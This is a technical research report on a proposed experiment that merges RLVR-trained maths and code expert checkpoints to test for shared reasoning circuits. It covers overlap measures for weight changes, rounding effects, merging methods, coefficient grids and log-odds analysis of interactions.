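(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms belong to neither expert and would show up as an interaction between them. Wu and colleagues' main adapter merge combined the factors directly, but they also tried stacking the factors into one larger adapter. Stacking reproduces the sum of the products exactly, so it is the version to use here.

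Every expert was trained in two versions, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. Each LoRA expert scored within 1.4 points of its fully fine-tuned counterpart on its own domain. Effects on other domains were less consistent. In the smaller model, code training lowered the AIME 2025 score by 1.9 points with full fine-tuning but raised it by 1.6 with LoRA. This difference may be due to chance, but there were no repeat runs to check.

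LoRA doesn't save much computing time either. Wu and colleagues report that generating answers takes up most of each training step, so LoRA mainly saves memory. Full fine-tuning is therefore the better choice for the main test, with LoRA as a fallback if memory is short.

### A raw or a fine-tuned base

An expert trained directly from a raw pretrained model has to learn to format answers as well as get them right. The task vectors of two such experts would then contain similar formatting changes, which are easy to mistake for shared reasoning. Such a model can also be hard to train. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, reinforcement learning on code can hardly proceed from Qwen3-4B-Base, because the model rarely writes well-formed code and so rarely earns a reward.

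Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning puts the common habits into the base checkpoint, so subtracting that checkpoint from each expert removes them. But it may also build the circuits the test is meant to detect. In *To Mix or To Merge*, fine-tuning on 14 million examples, about 21% maths and 28% code, raised the AIME 2024 score from 9.7% to 56.0% before any reinforcement learning. Merging the resulting experts tests only what reinforcement learning changed.

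The base model also needs room to improve. In Wu and colleagues' smaller model, maths training added only 3.2 points on AIME 2025, so a one-point error in the merged model's score changes retention by 31 percentage points. In their larger model, Qwen3-8B, training added 20.2 points, and the same error changes retention by 5 percentage points.

### Matching by steps, gain or size

Two experts trained for the same number of steps can be at different stages. After 400 steps in *To Mix or To Merge*, the maths expert had gained 21.6 points on AIME 2024 and the code expert 9.1 on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems. Matching checkpoints by the share of final gain reached works better than matching by points gained, because points on different benchmarks aren't comparable. For example, one could use the first checkpoint at which each expert reaches 80% of its final gain.

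The interaction between two task vectors, ab uᵀHv, is proportional to the length of each. If the maths vectors are twice as long as the code vectors and nothing else differs, two maths experts will interact twice as strongly as a maths expert and a code expert. A reader could mistake this for evidence that maths and code share less circuitry.

A reasonable plan is to use checkpoints with the same number of training steps for the main comparison, report each one's gain and the length of its weight change, and repeat the comparison with checkpoints whose weight changes have equal length. Changing the merge coefficients can also equalise the lengths, and this probably approximates stopping training earlier because RLVR training follows a nearly straight path.

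The length of the joint model's training also has to be chosen. Wu and colleagues trained their joint model for 800 steps and each expert for 300, but the joint model was trained on only 25,800 maths prompts, compared with 38,400 for the maths expert, because its training was split among five domains. In a test of two domains, training the joint model for twice as many steps as each expert, with equal shares of maths and code, gives each domain the same number of prompts as its expert had.

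### When to stop training

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that training each expert until its score stops improving can make merges worse. They fine-tuned an image model on eight classification tasks and a language model, T5-Base, on seven language tasks. They trained the experts for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged them at each stage.

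For T5-Base, the experts' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% at 256 training steps to 81.9% at 2,048, while the accuracy of a merge that added their task vectors fell by 3.7 points. Similarly, the image experts gained 1.6 points while their merge lost about 3. Merges of LoRA experts often lost more. With TIES, a merging method that drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts, the merged image model fell over 16 points from its peak.

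Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the image examples accounted for over half of the training loss, and over half of the examples the model forgot after merging were among the hardest 30%. But dropping the hardest examples from training made the merges worse, so they recommend stopping early. When they stopped training the T5 experts once validation accuracy levelled off, after 485 steps on average, the merged model reached 75.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% when the experts were trained for 2,048 steps.

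None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to it. Supervised training can force a model to memorise a mislabelled example, whereas GRPO gets no signal from a problem that every sampled answer fails. But GRPO also gets no signal from problems that every answer passes, so the later stages of RLVR concentrate on harder problems too.

The limited evidence from RLVR is mixed. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a merge of experts trained for 200 steps averaged 57.0 across nine benchmarks, while the best weight merge of the 400-step experts averaged 61.0. This shows no sign of overtraining by step 400, although the study doesn't specify how it merged the 200-step experts. In Wu and colleagues' smaller model, instruction-following training lowered the score on a tool-use benchmark by 9.8 points, and the drop grew as training continued.

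Even for supervised experts, no single stopping point suits every merging method. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained adapters for three Qwen 3.5 models and saved checkpoints at 0.25 to 5 times the number of steps that minimised validation loss. Simple averaging worked best with undertrained experts and had lost 14 to 23 points by the last checkpoint. TIES worked best well past the minimum, contrary to Horoi and colleagues' result. The best stopping point for adding task vectors fell in between, though on maths it was the earliest checkpoint.

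Long training may confound the circuit test by creating interference that has nothing to do with reasoning circuits. It is safest to repeat the merge at several stages of training, such as 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps, and to choose the main stage in advance, because picking the one with the best merged score would bias the interaction upwards.

### Checkpoints available for reuse

The experts from *To Mix or To Merge* are the most convenient starting point. Wang, Long and colleagues released their checkpoints on Hugging Face and ModelScope on 7 September 2026, and suggest weight merging as one use for them. The fine-tuned base checkpoint is the one to subtract from each expert. Its Hugging Face repository shows no licence, so anyone who plans to redistribute a merged model should ask permission first. The study's cost figures list one run per domain, so the second seeds are still missing.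 Its joint model covers all five domains.

The base checkpoint is stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%. Rounding can erase or exaggerate weight changes smaller than this gap. New runs should save 32-bit weights where possible, which takes about 16 GB per checkpoint for a model of this size.

Wu and colleagues trained 20 experts, using both full fine-tuning and adapters in five domains on two models, so their experts would suit a comparison of the two methods. Their paper links to GitHub and Hugging Face, but a researcher would need to check that the weights are there and what licence covers them before relying on these experts.

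### The minimum set and its cost

The table gives the compute needed for a complete two-domain test, based on each study's published GPU-hours per expert. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training took 4,782 GPU-hours for a maths expert and 6,404 for a coding expert.

| Checkpoints | *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B, 400 steps | Wu and colleagues, 4B, 300 steps | Wu and colleagues, 8B, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
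| One existing base checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two maths experts | 9,564 | 3,648 | 3,694 |
| Two code experts | 12,808 | 2,870 | 1,340 |
| One joint model (estimate) | 11,186 | 3,259 | 2,517 |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Storage only | Storage only | Storage only |
| Total | 33,558 | 9,777 | 7,551 |

The joint estimate assumes that joint training takes twice as many steps as training one expert, with half the steps on each domain. The same method underestimates the five-domain joint runs in the two studies by 2% to 18%, so the real figure may be somewhat higher. The two studies' hours also aren't directly comparable, because the hardware may differ and *To Mix or To Merge* allowed answers twice as long. The 4B version of Wu and colleagues' recipe would take about 13 days on 32 GPUs, the number they used.

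Reusing the released maths and coding experts cuts the first total to 22,372. If money is very short, the joint model should be cut before the second seeds. The smallest useful version of the experiment uses the released base model and both released experts, trains one more maths expert for about 4,782 GPU-hours, and scores only maths. The new run has to follow the original training recipe closely, or the two maths experts will look less alike than they should. A placebo expert, trained on rewards unrelated to correctness, would be worth adding.

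## Comparing the weight changes before merging

Comparing the two experts' task vectors takes little compute because it needs no further training or test problems. The comparison can reveal mistakes. For example, a cosine near 1 between a maths and a code expert probably means that someone subtracted the wrong base model. Some results also make one hypothesis slightly more likely than another, but they can't settle whether maths and code share circuits, because a circuit depends on how weights work together and a task vector only lists how far each weight moved.

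### Four measurements

A small example shows how the usual four measurements can disagree. Suppose each run changed only two weights in a large matrix.

| | Weight from input 1 to output 1 | Weight from input 2 to output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths run | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Code run | +0.001 | −0.001 |
| Both added | +0.002 | 0 |

| Measurement | Formula | Value here | Value by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
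| Support overlap (Jaccard index) | weights both runs changed ÷ weights either run changed | 1 | pq / (p + q − pq) |
| Sign agreement | share of the weights both runs changed that moved the same way | 50% | 50% |
| Cosine similarity | uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) | 0 | 0 |
| Subspace overlap | ‖P₁ᵀP₂‖² / k | 1 | k / d |

In the first row, p and q are the fractions of all weights that each run changed. The last row uses a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength (its singular value). P₁ and P₂ hold the k strongest output directions of the two weight changes, and d is the number of outputs. The same formula works for input directions.

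In this example the vectors are perpendicular, but adding them doubles the change to the first weight and cancels the change to the second. The cosine doesn't show this because the positive contribution from the first weight and the negative contribution from the second sum to zero.

### Support overlap and chance

Two runs that each change many weights will overlap a lot even if they are unrelated. If both change a random 30% of the weights, the formula gives 0.09 / 0.51 = 0.18, and at 60% it gives 0.43. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the densities. The maths and coding experts in *To Mix or To Merge* overlapped at about 0.45, against 0.18 for random masks of roughly the same density.

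Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, compared three agents that different groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The coding agent changed 3.2% of the weights, the tool-use agent 46.2% and the long-context memory agent 54.3%. They call a change unique if neither of the other agents changed that weight. Of the tool-use agent's changes, 40.8% were unique, as were 47.5% of the memory agent's. If each agent had changed the same number of weights at random, the shares would be 44.2% and 52.1%, so these results don't by themselves suggest much task-specific learning. Only the coding agent was far from chance, with 6.3% unique compared with an expected 24.6%. The percentages of weights changed are also hard to interpret because, as McClendon points out, the groups used different algorithms, data and training budgets.

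### How rounding changes the support

RLVR software commonly stores the model in bfloat16, a format in which the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with the size of the number. The optimiser may keep a more precise copy, but a stored weight changes only after its updates add up to about half a gap, enough to round it to a different number. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the usual optimiser moves a weight by roughly 10⁻⁶ per step. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so the stored value changes after about 60 steps in the same direction. Near 0.0005, the gap is about 0.000004 and two steps are enough.

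The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 10⁻⁵, and found that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged in the released models they examined. However, a weight near 0.0005 can move by two steps between adjacent bfloat16 values and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues used a relative threshold of 0.1%, which is smaller than any possible change to a bfloat16 number, so every stored change counts. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, although in a largely different set of models.

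Raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity. The paper also cites work in which the sparsity mostly disappeared when weights were stored in 32-bit precision, with no improvement in task performance. The number of weights that appear to change therefore depends partly on storage precision. A test on maths and code should use 32-bit weights and compute the overlap between the two sets of changed weights at several thresholds for what counts as a change.

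The visible changes still matter. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one reinforcement-learning run, training only the weights that had visibly changed the first time and freezing the rest. The new model scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 69.8% for the original.

The main proposed cause of sparse weight changes is training on text close to what the model would write anyway. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, whereas training on unfamiliar preference data left only about 7% unchanged. A sparse task vector is therefore not evidence that training changed a small reasoning circuit.

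### Why a common footprint may not be a common circuit

Training runs from the same base checkpoint tend to change the same weights, even when they learn different things. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the share of one run's changed weights that a second run also changed. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. The correlation is between the two runs' yes-or-no maps of which weights changed.

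| What differed between the runs | Observed share | Share by chance | Observed ÷ chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 1.65 | 0.38 |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 1.83 | 0.26 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 2.57 | 0.33 |

The second row compares a run trained on general preference data with one trained on answers to maths problems. Relative to chance, these two runs overlapped slightly more than two runs on identical data did, but their correlation was lower, so which pair looks more alike can depend on the statistic. Neither statistic shows the large gap one would expect if the footprint mainly reflected what a run had learned. This evidence comes from only a few runs, and the first two rows used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, rather than RLVR. The last row also used a different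 base model.

RLVR runs show a similar pattern. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and training recipes. In one block of the network, the average Jaccard overlap between their weight changes ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across the weight matrices, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows or columns. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed.

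They explain this by the geometry of the base model, which steers training towards some weights and away from others, whatever the data. Rounding then hides small changes to the less favoured weights. In one test, they rotated the model's weights without changing its function, and the overlap disappeared. This is strong evidence against treating support as a map of circuits, because the rotated model performs the same computation in different coordinates.

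Rounding could also produce some overlap without any such steering. Suppose a typical change survives rounding in half of a matrix's weights and is lost in the other half because those weights are too large. Two runs that learned unrelated things would then change the same half, for a Jaccard overlap of 1. Random masks that each cover half the weights would overlap at only 0.33, so they are too easy a baseline.

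A better baseline comes from shuffling each expert's 32-bit changes within every weight matrix, adding them to the base checkpoint, rounding the result, and measuring the overlap again. This keeps the effect of rounding but destroys whatever the expert learned. It doesn't account for the base model's geometry, so the maths–code overlap also needs comparing with the overlap between two maths experts and between the maths expert and a placebo expert. If the placebo overlaps with the maths expert as much as the code expert does, the maths–code overlap is no evidence of shared reasoning.

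### What happens to the singular values

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same first author, describes RLVR weight changes in terms of singular values and directions. In a reasoning model trained with more than 3,000 steps of RLVR, changes in the singular values made up only about 2% of the total weight change, compared with 32% for the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

A small random change would barely move the singular values either, so their stability under RLVR doesn't show that RLVR protects them. A square matrix with 2,000 rows has four million weights but only 2,000 singular values, so a small random change puts about 1/√2000, or 2.2%, of its length into them. Zhu and colleagues compared both training methods with a random change, using a measure that equals 1 when the change is random. RLVR was close to random, scoring 1.02 to 1.35 on average, depending on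 the type of matrix, while supervised fine-tuning was far from random, scoring 89 to 1,364.

A more informative experiment put the base model's singular values back into the trained model while leaving its new directions in place. The model kept most of its gains. Putting the trained model's singular values into the base model, with the old directions, did not give comparable gains. So what RLVR teaches a model is mostly in the directions, and comparing two experts' singular values would show both close to the base checkpoint, whatever they had learned.

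### The AppWorld study

The most careful calibration of these measures for reinforcement learning comes from McClendon's AppWorld study of July 2026, whose two specialists differed only in the difficulty of their training tasks. All its models used rank-16 LoRA adapters on 252 weight matrices. Each model made six attempts per task, and the reward for an attempt was the fraction of the task's unit tests it passed. Training ran for about ten rounds. McClendon kept each model's checkpoint with the highest training reward, which was round 5 for both specialists and round 9 for a joint model trained on both sets of tasks.

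McClendon merged the specialists in two ways. TIES averages the two specialists' changes to a weight when they have the same sign, and keeps the larger change when the signs differ. RAM+, Yuan and colleagues' method, averages the changes to weights that both specialists changed and slightly amplifies changes that only one of them made. McClendon then tested every model on 168 new tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed, out of 168 | Average share of unit tests passed |
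|---|---|---|
| Base | 11 | not available |
| Difficulty-1 specialist | 21 | 37.9% |
| Difficulty-2 specialist | 23 | 52.3% |
| Joint model | 27 | 53.9% |
| TIES merge | 24 | 44.6% |
| RAM+ merge | 26 | 45.9% |

None of the comparisons that McClendon tested among the five trained models showed a statistically significant difference in completed tasks. The best and worst models differed by only six tasks, and 63 of the 168 tasks were so hard that no model completed more than one of them. Models with similar totals did not always complete the same tasks. The joint model completed 14 tasks that the RAM+ merge failed, and failed 13 that the merge completed.

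The share of unit tests passed is a finer score, and both merges did significantly worse on it than the joint model and the difficulty-2 specialist. (McClendon writes that both specialists beat the merges, but the difficulty-1 specialist has the lowest average in the study's table.) McClendon warns against treating this as proof that merging destroys ability, because the merges completed slightly more tasks than the difficulty-2 specialist. Both merges mostly average the two changes, so each specialist's contribution is roughly halved. Distinguishing this dilution from interference would also require testing each task vector alone at half strength.

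The sets of weights that the two specialists changed overlapped by about 65%, which McClendon attributes to their adapters being on the same matrices. The cosine between the task vectors rose from 0.002 after the first round to 0.103 after the ninth. Among weights that both specialists changed, 51.9% moved in the same direction. McClendon describes this sign agreement as chance, but it is what one would expect from the cosine. If the paired changes follow a joint bell curve, sign agreement equals ½ + arcsin(cosine)/π, and a cosine of 0.06, the low end of McClendon's range, gives 51.9%. Sign agreement therefore adds almost no information here beyond the cosine.

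McClendon compared the specialists' cosine with a floor, measured between two random adapters of the same shape, and a ceiling, measured between two checkpoints from the same run. The floor was below 0.0001 in absolute value, and the ceiling was about 0.8. The specialists' similarity is not due to chance, because with this many weights even a cosine of 0.01 would be far larger than chance produces.

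It is better to compute cosines between weight changes from every weight than from a random projection. *To Mix or To Merge* projected its experts' changes onto 256 random directions first, on the grounds that cosines can mislead in high-dimensional spaces. But unrelated vectors in 256 dimensions typically have cosines of around ±0.06, so a single projected comparison could not have detected the similarity that McClendon found. For adapters, using every weight takes little compute, because the inner product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals that of B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ, which are 16 × 16 matrices at rank 16.

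The ceiling is less useful because a later checkpoint's weight change includes the earlier checkpoint's. Even if every training step were equally long and perpendicular to all the others, the weight changes at the fifth and eighth checkpoints would have a cosine of √(5/8), or 0.79.

LoRA may also limit how similar two separate runs can look. The matrix B starts at zero and A starts with random values, so the first changes involve only the 16 input directions in A. If two runs start with different A matrices, their first changes to a matrix with 4,000 inputs will have a cosine of about 16/4,000 = 0.004, even if they train on the same data. This limit loosens as A trains, but two adapters could learn the same thing and still have a cosine far below 0.8. Researchers who have to use adapters should start every expert from the same A.

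McClendon trained each model once, so there is no second run on the same tasks to compare with the observed cosine of 0.10. If two difficulty-1 specialists had a cosine of 0.12, the observed value would mean that the two difficulties produced almost the same change, whereas a cosine of 0.6 would mean that the changes were mostly different. The study also covers only one pair of specialists on one benchmark, with short training runs, and McClendon lists these limits.

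### The dispute over cosine

Researchers disagree about whether a low cosine makes experts merge better. Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue that it does in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*. They derive how much the score on one task changes when the other task's vector is added to the merge. The derivation has two steps, written here in this report's symbols.

1. Keep only the first-order term of the expansion, so that S(au + bv) − S(au) ≈ b gᵀv.
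2. Assume that the gradient g points along u, because a task vector is an accumulation of gradient steps. The difference is then proportional to b uᵀv.

If u and v are perpendicular, the difference is zero and neither task affects the other. Xiong and colleagues therefore search for a single vector δ to subtract from every task vector. They choose δ to make the task vectors more nearly perpendicular, and keep it small so that each expert still works. On two image models, merges of the adjusted vectors were 2.8 and 1.5 percentage points more accurate than TIES merges.

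The derivation supports a narrower claim than the one drawn from it. The difference in step 1 is exactly transfer plus interaction, and the first-order term covers only the transfer. The formula also implies that a positive cosine should help, since moving along v then raises the score on the first task.

It therefore can't explain the result that McClendon cites as causal evidence, which is that merges collapsed when the cosine was raised. The curvature terms that the derivation drops could explain the collapse. Suppose every expert contains the same extra component, and the damage it does grows with the square of its length. One copy may do too little damage to notice, but a merge of eight experts contains eight copies, which together do 64 times the damage.

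*No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) supports the other side of the dispute. Along with the weak correlation mentioned earlier, McClendon cites the paper's finding that task vectors with a small cosine similarity can still overlap substantially in their leading singular subspaces. The two-weight example above shows how this can happen.

These findings are compatible. Xiong and colleagues forced the cosine up, which probably added a large common component, while Marczak and colleagues studied the differences that arise among ordinary experts. A large enough common component can ruin a merge even if the small cosines of ordinary experts predict little.

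For the circuit test, it is better to keep δ than to subtract it, because a shared change to a circuit would most likely be in the component that all the experts have in common. The merging method in *ISO* offers a way to check whether doubling this component harms the merged model. It chooses the merge coefficients so that the combined change contains each expert's own direction at its original strength. For two equally long changes with cosine ρ, both coefficients are 1/(1 + ρ), or 0.91 when ρ is 0.1. If the merge does badly with both coefficients at 1 but well at 1/(1 + ρ), doubling of the common component is a likely cause. At a cosine of 0.1, the two merges will probably be too similar for this check to be useful.

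### Input and output directions

Subspace overlap is the most promising of the four measurements for this test, because it can treat what a weight matrix responds to separately from what it produces. Suppose the maths run strengthens the connection from an input direction m to an output direction p, and the code run strengthens the connection from a different input direction c to the same p:

maths change = p mᵀ

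code change = p cᵀ

If m and c are perpendicular, the cosine between the two changes is 0, the output overlap is 1, and the input overlap is 0. A gated circuit might look like this inside one matrix, with equations and program syntax activating the same later computation. Both overlaps would be high if the two runs changed one shared connection, and probably low if they changed parallel circuits. No published study seems to have tested this interpretation on RLVR experts.

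A result in *ISO* suggests that both the output and input subspaces of the weights need to be measured. Zhu and colleagues took a vision-language model that had gone through two stages of reinforcement learning and tried to reconstruct its trained weights while keeping one of the two original subspaces. The best reconstructions missed 45% of the weight change when they kept the output subspace and 42% when they kept the input subspace, so training had changed both.

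Each expert's subspace should come from its own task vector. The experts' full weight matrices are so close to the base checkpoint that any two experts would appear to overlap almost completely. Marczak and colleagues build a "common subspace" from the strongest directions of the summed changes, which works for merging but can mislead here. If the maths and code runs each made one strong change in unrelated directions, the sum would contain both, and both would count as common.

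The number of directions, k, also needs care. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had over 99% of the maximum rank, so a handful of directions may account for only a small part of the change. Rounding alone would give even a simple change nearly full rank, so the high rank is weak evidence that the learning itself was spread across many directions. It is best to report the overlap at several values of k, with the share of each task vector's squared length that those k directions contain.

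A high output overlap may still have nothing to do with reasoning. The base model may have a few output directions that almost any training strengthens, or both experts may have learned to write longer answers. The placebo expert helps check for the first possibility, and the two maths experts show how high the overlaps get with identical training problems. A gated circuit can also fail to produce the pattern. If the maths gate is in layer 10 and the code gate is in layer 12, the two runs change different matrices, and no comparison within a single matrix will show that both gates lead to the same checker.

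## Merging the checkpoints and scoring the result

Merging puts both sets of changes in one network, so it can reveal interactions between layers that comparing matrices one at a time would miss. The merging method must not create or remove such interactions itself, or the measurement will be wrong.

### Four ways to combine two task vectors

Suppose the two runs changed only three weights, and the maths score equals the sum of the changes. The true interaction is then zero, because each change adds the same amount to the score whatever the others are. Any measured interaction must come from the merging method.

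| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths task vector | +4 | +3 | 0 | 7 |
| Code task vector | +2 | −1 | +3 | 4 |
| Addition | +6 | +2 | +3 | 11 |
| Averaging | +3 | +1 | +1.5 | 5.5 |
| TIES, without trimming | +3 | +3 | +3 | 9 |
| DARE, one random draw | +8 | −2 | +6 | 12 |

Plain addition, or task arithmetic, gives exactly 7 + 4. Averaging, which uses coefficients of 0.5, gives half of that.

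Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Trim. Keep the largest entries of each task vector (20% of them in the default recipe) and reset the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the entries of all the task vectors and take the sign of the total.
3. Average the agreeing entries. Take the mean of the nonzero entries that have the elected sign and discard the others.

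TIES then multiplies the result by one coefficient and adds it to the base checkpoint. In the example, the two vectors have the same sign at weight 1, so TIES averages them. They have opposite signs at weight 2, so it deletes the code run's −1. Only the code run changed weight 3, so that change stays at full strength. The merged model scores 9, so the interaction appears to be 9 − 7 − 4 = −2, although the true value is zero. Rescaling the single vectors cannot correct this, because the merge halves the code run's change to weight 1, drops its change to weight 2 and keeps its change to weight 3 in full. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) points out that the sign step does nothing when there is only one task vector. TIES therefore treats the merged model differently from the single-vector models it has to be compared with.

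DARE, short for "drop and rescale", comes from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023). It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, multiplies the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p), and then merges as usual. In the table, p is 0.5. The random draw dropped the maths run's change to weight 2 and the code run's change to weight 1, and rescaling doubled the other changes. Rescaling keeps the expected output of a linear layer the same, and with it Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the entries without much loss in performance. Without it, dropping 30% or 40% noticeably hurt performance. Their models had been through supervised fine-tuning, which changed most weights by no more than 0.002. DARE stopped working when further pretraining had changed weights by around 0.03.

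DARE distorts the test less than TIES does. If the random draws for the two vectors are independent, the expected value of uᵀHv doesn't change, so the interaction is right on average to second order. But any single draw is noisy, so one would have to score many draws to estimate what addition gives directly. At p = 0.9, the surviving entries are also ten times larger and the whole vector is typically about three times as long. This moves the model further from the base checkpoint, where the second-order expansion is less reliable.

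TIES and DARE are meant to reduce interference and can produce better merged models. With tuned coefficients, TIES beat addition by 0.7 to 3.6 points in Yadav and colleagues' experiments. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that adding task vectors can have effects a linear model wouldn't predict, because a network's behaviour is not linear in its weights. Plain addition is the right method here because the test is meant to measure those effects, which an engineer would want to suppress.

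### A large comparison of merging methods

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested six merging methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they took 12 fine-tuned versions that other people had published, merged random subsets of 2 to 12 of them, and scored the results on 16 benchmarks. They conclude that only task arithmetic reliably helps. Every task arithmetic merge of six or more versions beat the base model, by 0.7 to 1.0 points on average. Iso-C, which makes all the singular values of the combined weight change equal, scored 5.4 points below the base model when merging 12 versions.

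This supports simple methods over elaborate ones, but it supports plain addition less than it seems to. With two versions, as in the maths–code test, task arithmetic beat the base model in 49% of cases, with an average change of −0.02 points. TIES did so in 78% of cases, though with a coefficient of 0.1 that barely changed the model. Hitit and colleagues also ran task arithmetic with a normalisation setting that divides the combined change by the sum of the coefficients, so they were averaging the 12 versions, with each at one twelfth of its strength. When they turned normalisation off and added all 12, accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient rose.

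The same normalisation setting has to be off for the maths–code test. With it on, a single task vector's coefficient of 0.5 would become 0.5/0.5 = 1, so every single-vector model would contain the full vector, whatever coefficient the researcher had chosen.

### The coefficient grid

Let the maths coefficient a and the code coefficient b each take the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This gives 25 models, including the base checkpoint (both 0) and the two experts (one coefficient 1, the other 0). Every model needs a score on maths and a score on code. Part of such a grid might look like this, with invented maths scores:

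| | No code vector | Code vector at 0.5 | Code vector at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maths vector | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| Maths vector at 0.5 | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| Maths vector at 1 | 60 | 60 | 59 |

The model made by averaging the two experts scores 53, 7 points below the maths expert, which gained 20 points in training to reach 60. The whole loss comes from halving the maths vector. With that vector alone at half strength, the model scores 52, and adding the code vector raises the score by 1. A merged model should always be compared with single vectors at the same coefficients, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did when they mapped disentanglement error over a grid of two coefficients.

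At half strength the interaction is 53 − 52 − 42 + 40 = −1, and at full strength it is 59 − 60 − 43 + 40 = −4, the fourfold increase that the second-order expansion predicts. If a real grid clearly departs from this pattern, the expansion doesn't hold at full strength, perhaps because the score has reached a ceiling.

Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient that worked best on validation data. Doing so here would favour the cells with the least interference. It is better to fix one main cell in advance, such as a = b = 1, and report the whole grid. The 16 cells that contain both vectors give 32 interactions across two domains, so even if none were real, one or two would probably pass a 5% significance test.

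Averaging scores across benchmarks can also hide large changes. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) trained a small model to play dialogue games and then scaled the resulting weight change. The average score on other benchmarks fell only from 44.24 to 44.14, even though a reasoning benchmark among them rose from 0 to 30.5 and an instruction-following benchmark fell from 68.5 to 51.9.

The merging and the scoring should both use 32-bit weights, because rounding to bfloat16 would change the merged weights so that they no longer match the coefficients in the grid. For example, if a weight in the maths expert is one bfloat16 gap above its value in the base checkpoint, a coefficient of 0.25 puts the merged value a quarter of a gap above the base value. Bfloat16 rounds that back down to the base value, so the change disappears. With a coefficient of 0.75, the merged value rounds up to the expert's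 value, which applies the full change.

### Reference merges

To judge the interaction of −4, one can compare it with the interactions in two reference merges:

- the maths expert's task vector u plus u′, the task vector of the second maths expert
- the maths expert's task vector at double strength, 2u

For small changes, the interactions in the maths–code merge and in these two merges are approximately uᵀHv, uᵀHu′ and uᵀHu, so all three measure the same kind of quantity. Continuing the invented example:

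| Added to the maths expert | Maths score | Gain from the added vector alone | Interaction | Share of that gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code vector | 59 | 3 | −4 | 133% |
| Second maths vector | 64 | 20 | −16 | 80% |
| Same maths vector again | 62 | 20 | −18 | 90% |

Measured by the share of its own gain lost in the merge, the code vector is at least as redundant as a second maths vector. It gained only 3 points on its own, and the merge lost all 3 and one more. The interaction between the two maths vectors is four times as large as the interaction between maths and code, but the code vector's gain was also smaller to begin with. The share is very uncertain when the gain is small, so the results should include columns for both the interaction and the share.

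The double-strength merge shows whether the test can detect redundancy. If doubling the maths vector also doubles the gain in score, the effects of even two identical changes add up in this model. A zero interaction between maths and code would then not be evidence that they use separate circuits.

Doubling a vector also moves the model further than merging two does. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is only about 1.4 times as long as either one. A model with the maths vector scaled by 1.4 would show the effect of distance alone.

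Merging two maths experts also helps avoid overinterpreting sign conflicts, which Yadav and colleagues found even between models trained on the same task. Code needs the same two reference merges because it may behave differently from maths.

### Accuracy and log-odds

As the earlier examples with odds showed, the limits of 0 and 1 on accuracy can change the size of an interaction and even its sign. The log-odds of a success rate p, ln(p / (1 − p)), have no upper or lower limit. The interaction contrast has the same form for accuracy and log-odds.

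| | Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Maths vector | 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| Code vector | 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| Both vectors | 94.7% | 18 | 2.89 |
| Interaction | −10.3 points | | 0 |

Here the maths vector multiplies the odds of a correct answer by six and the code vector doubles them, whether or not the other is present. The vectors look partly redundant when measured by accuracy, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and their combined gain is therefore 10 points smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

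Log-odds can also mislead if one averages success rates over problems before converting them. Suppose the base model solves two problems 10% and 90% of the time, and two task vectors each multiply the odds of success on both problems by nine. The average success rate is 50% at base, 74.4% with either vector and 94.9% with both, so the interaction in accuracy is −3.8 points. Converting the averages to log-odds gives an interaction of +0.80, although the log-odds interaction on each problem is exactly zero. A logistic regression with a separate difficulty term for each problem corrects this, and also handles problems that a model always or never solves.

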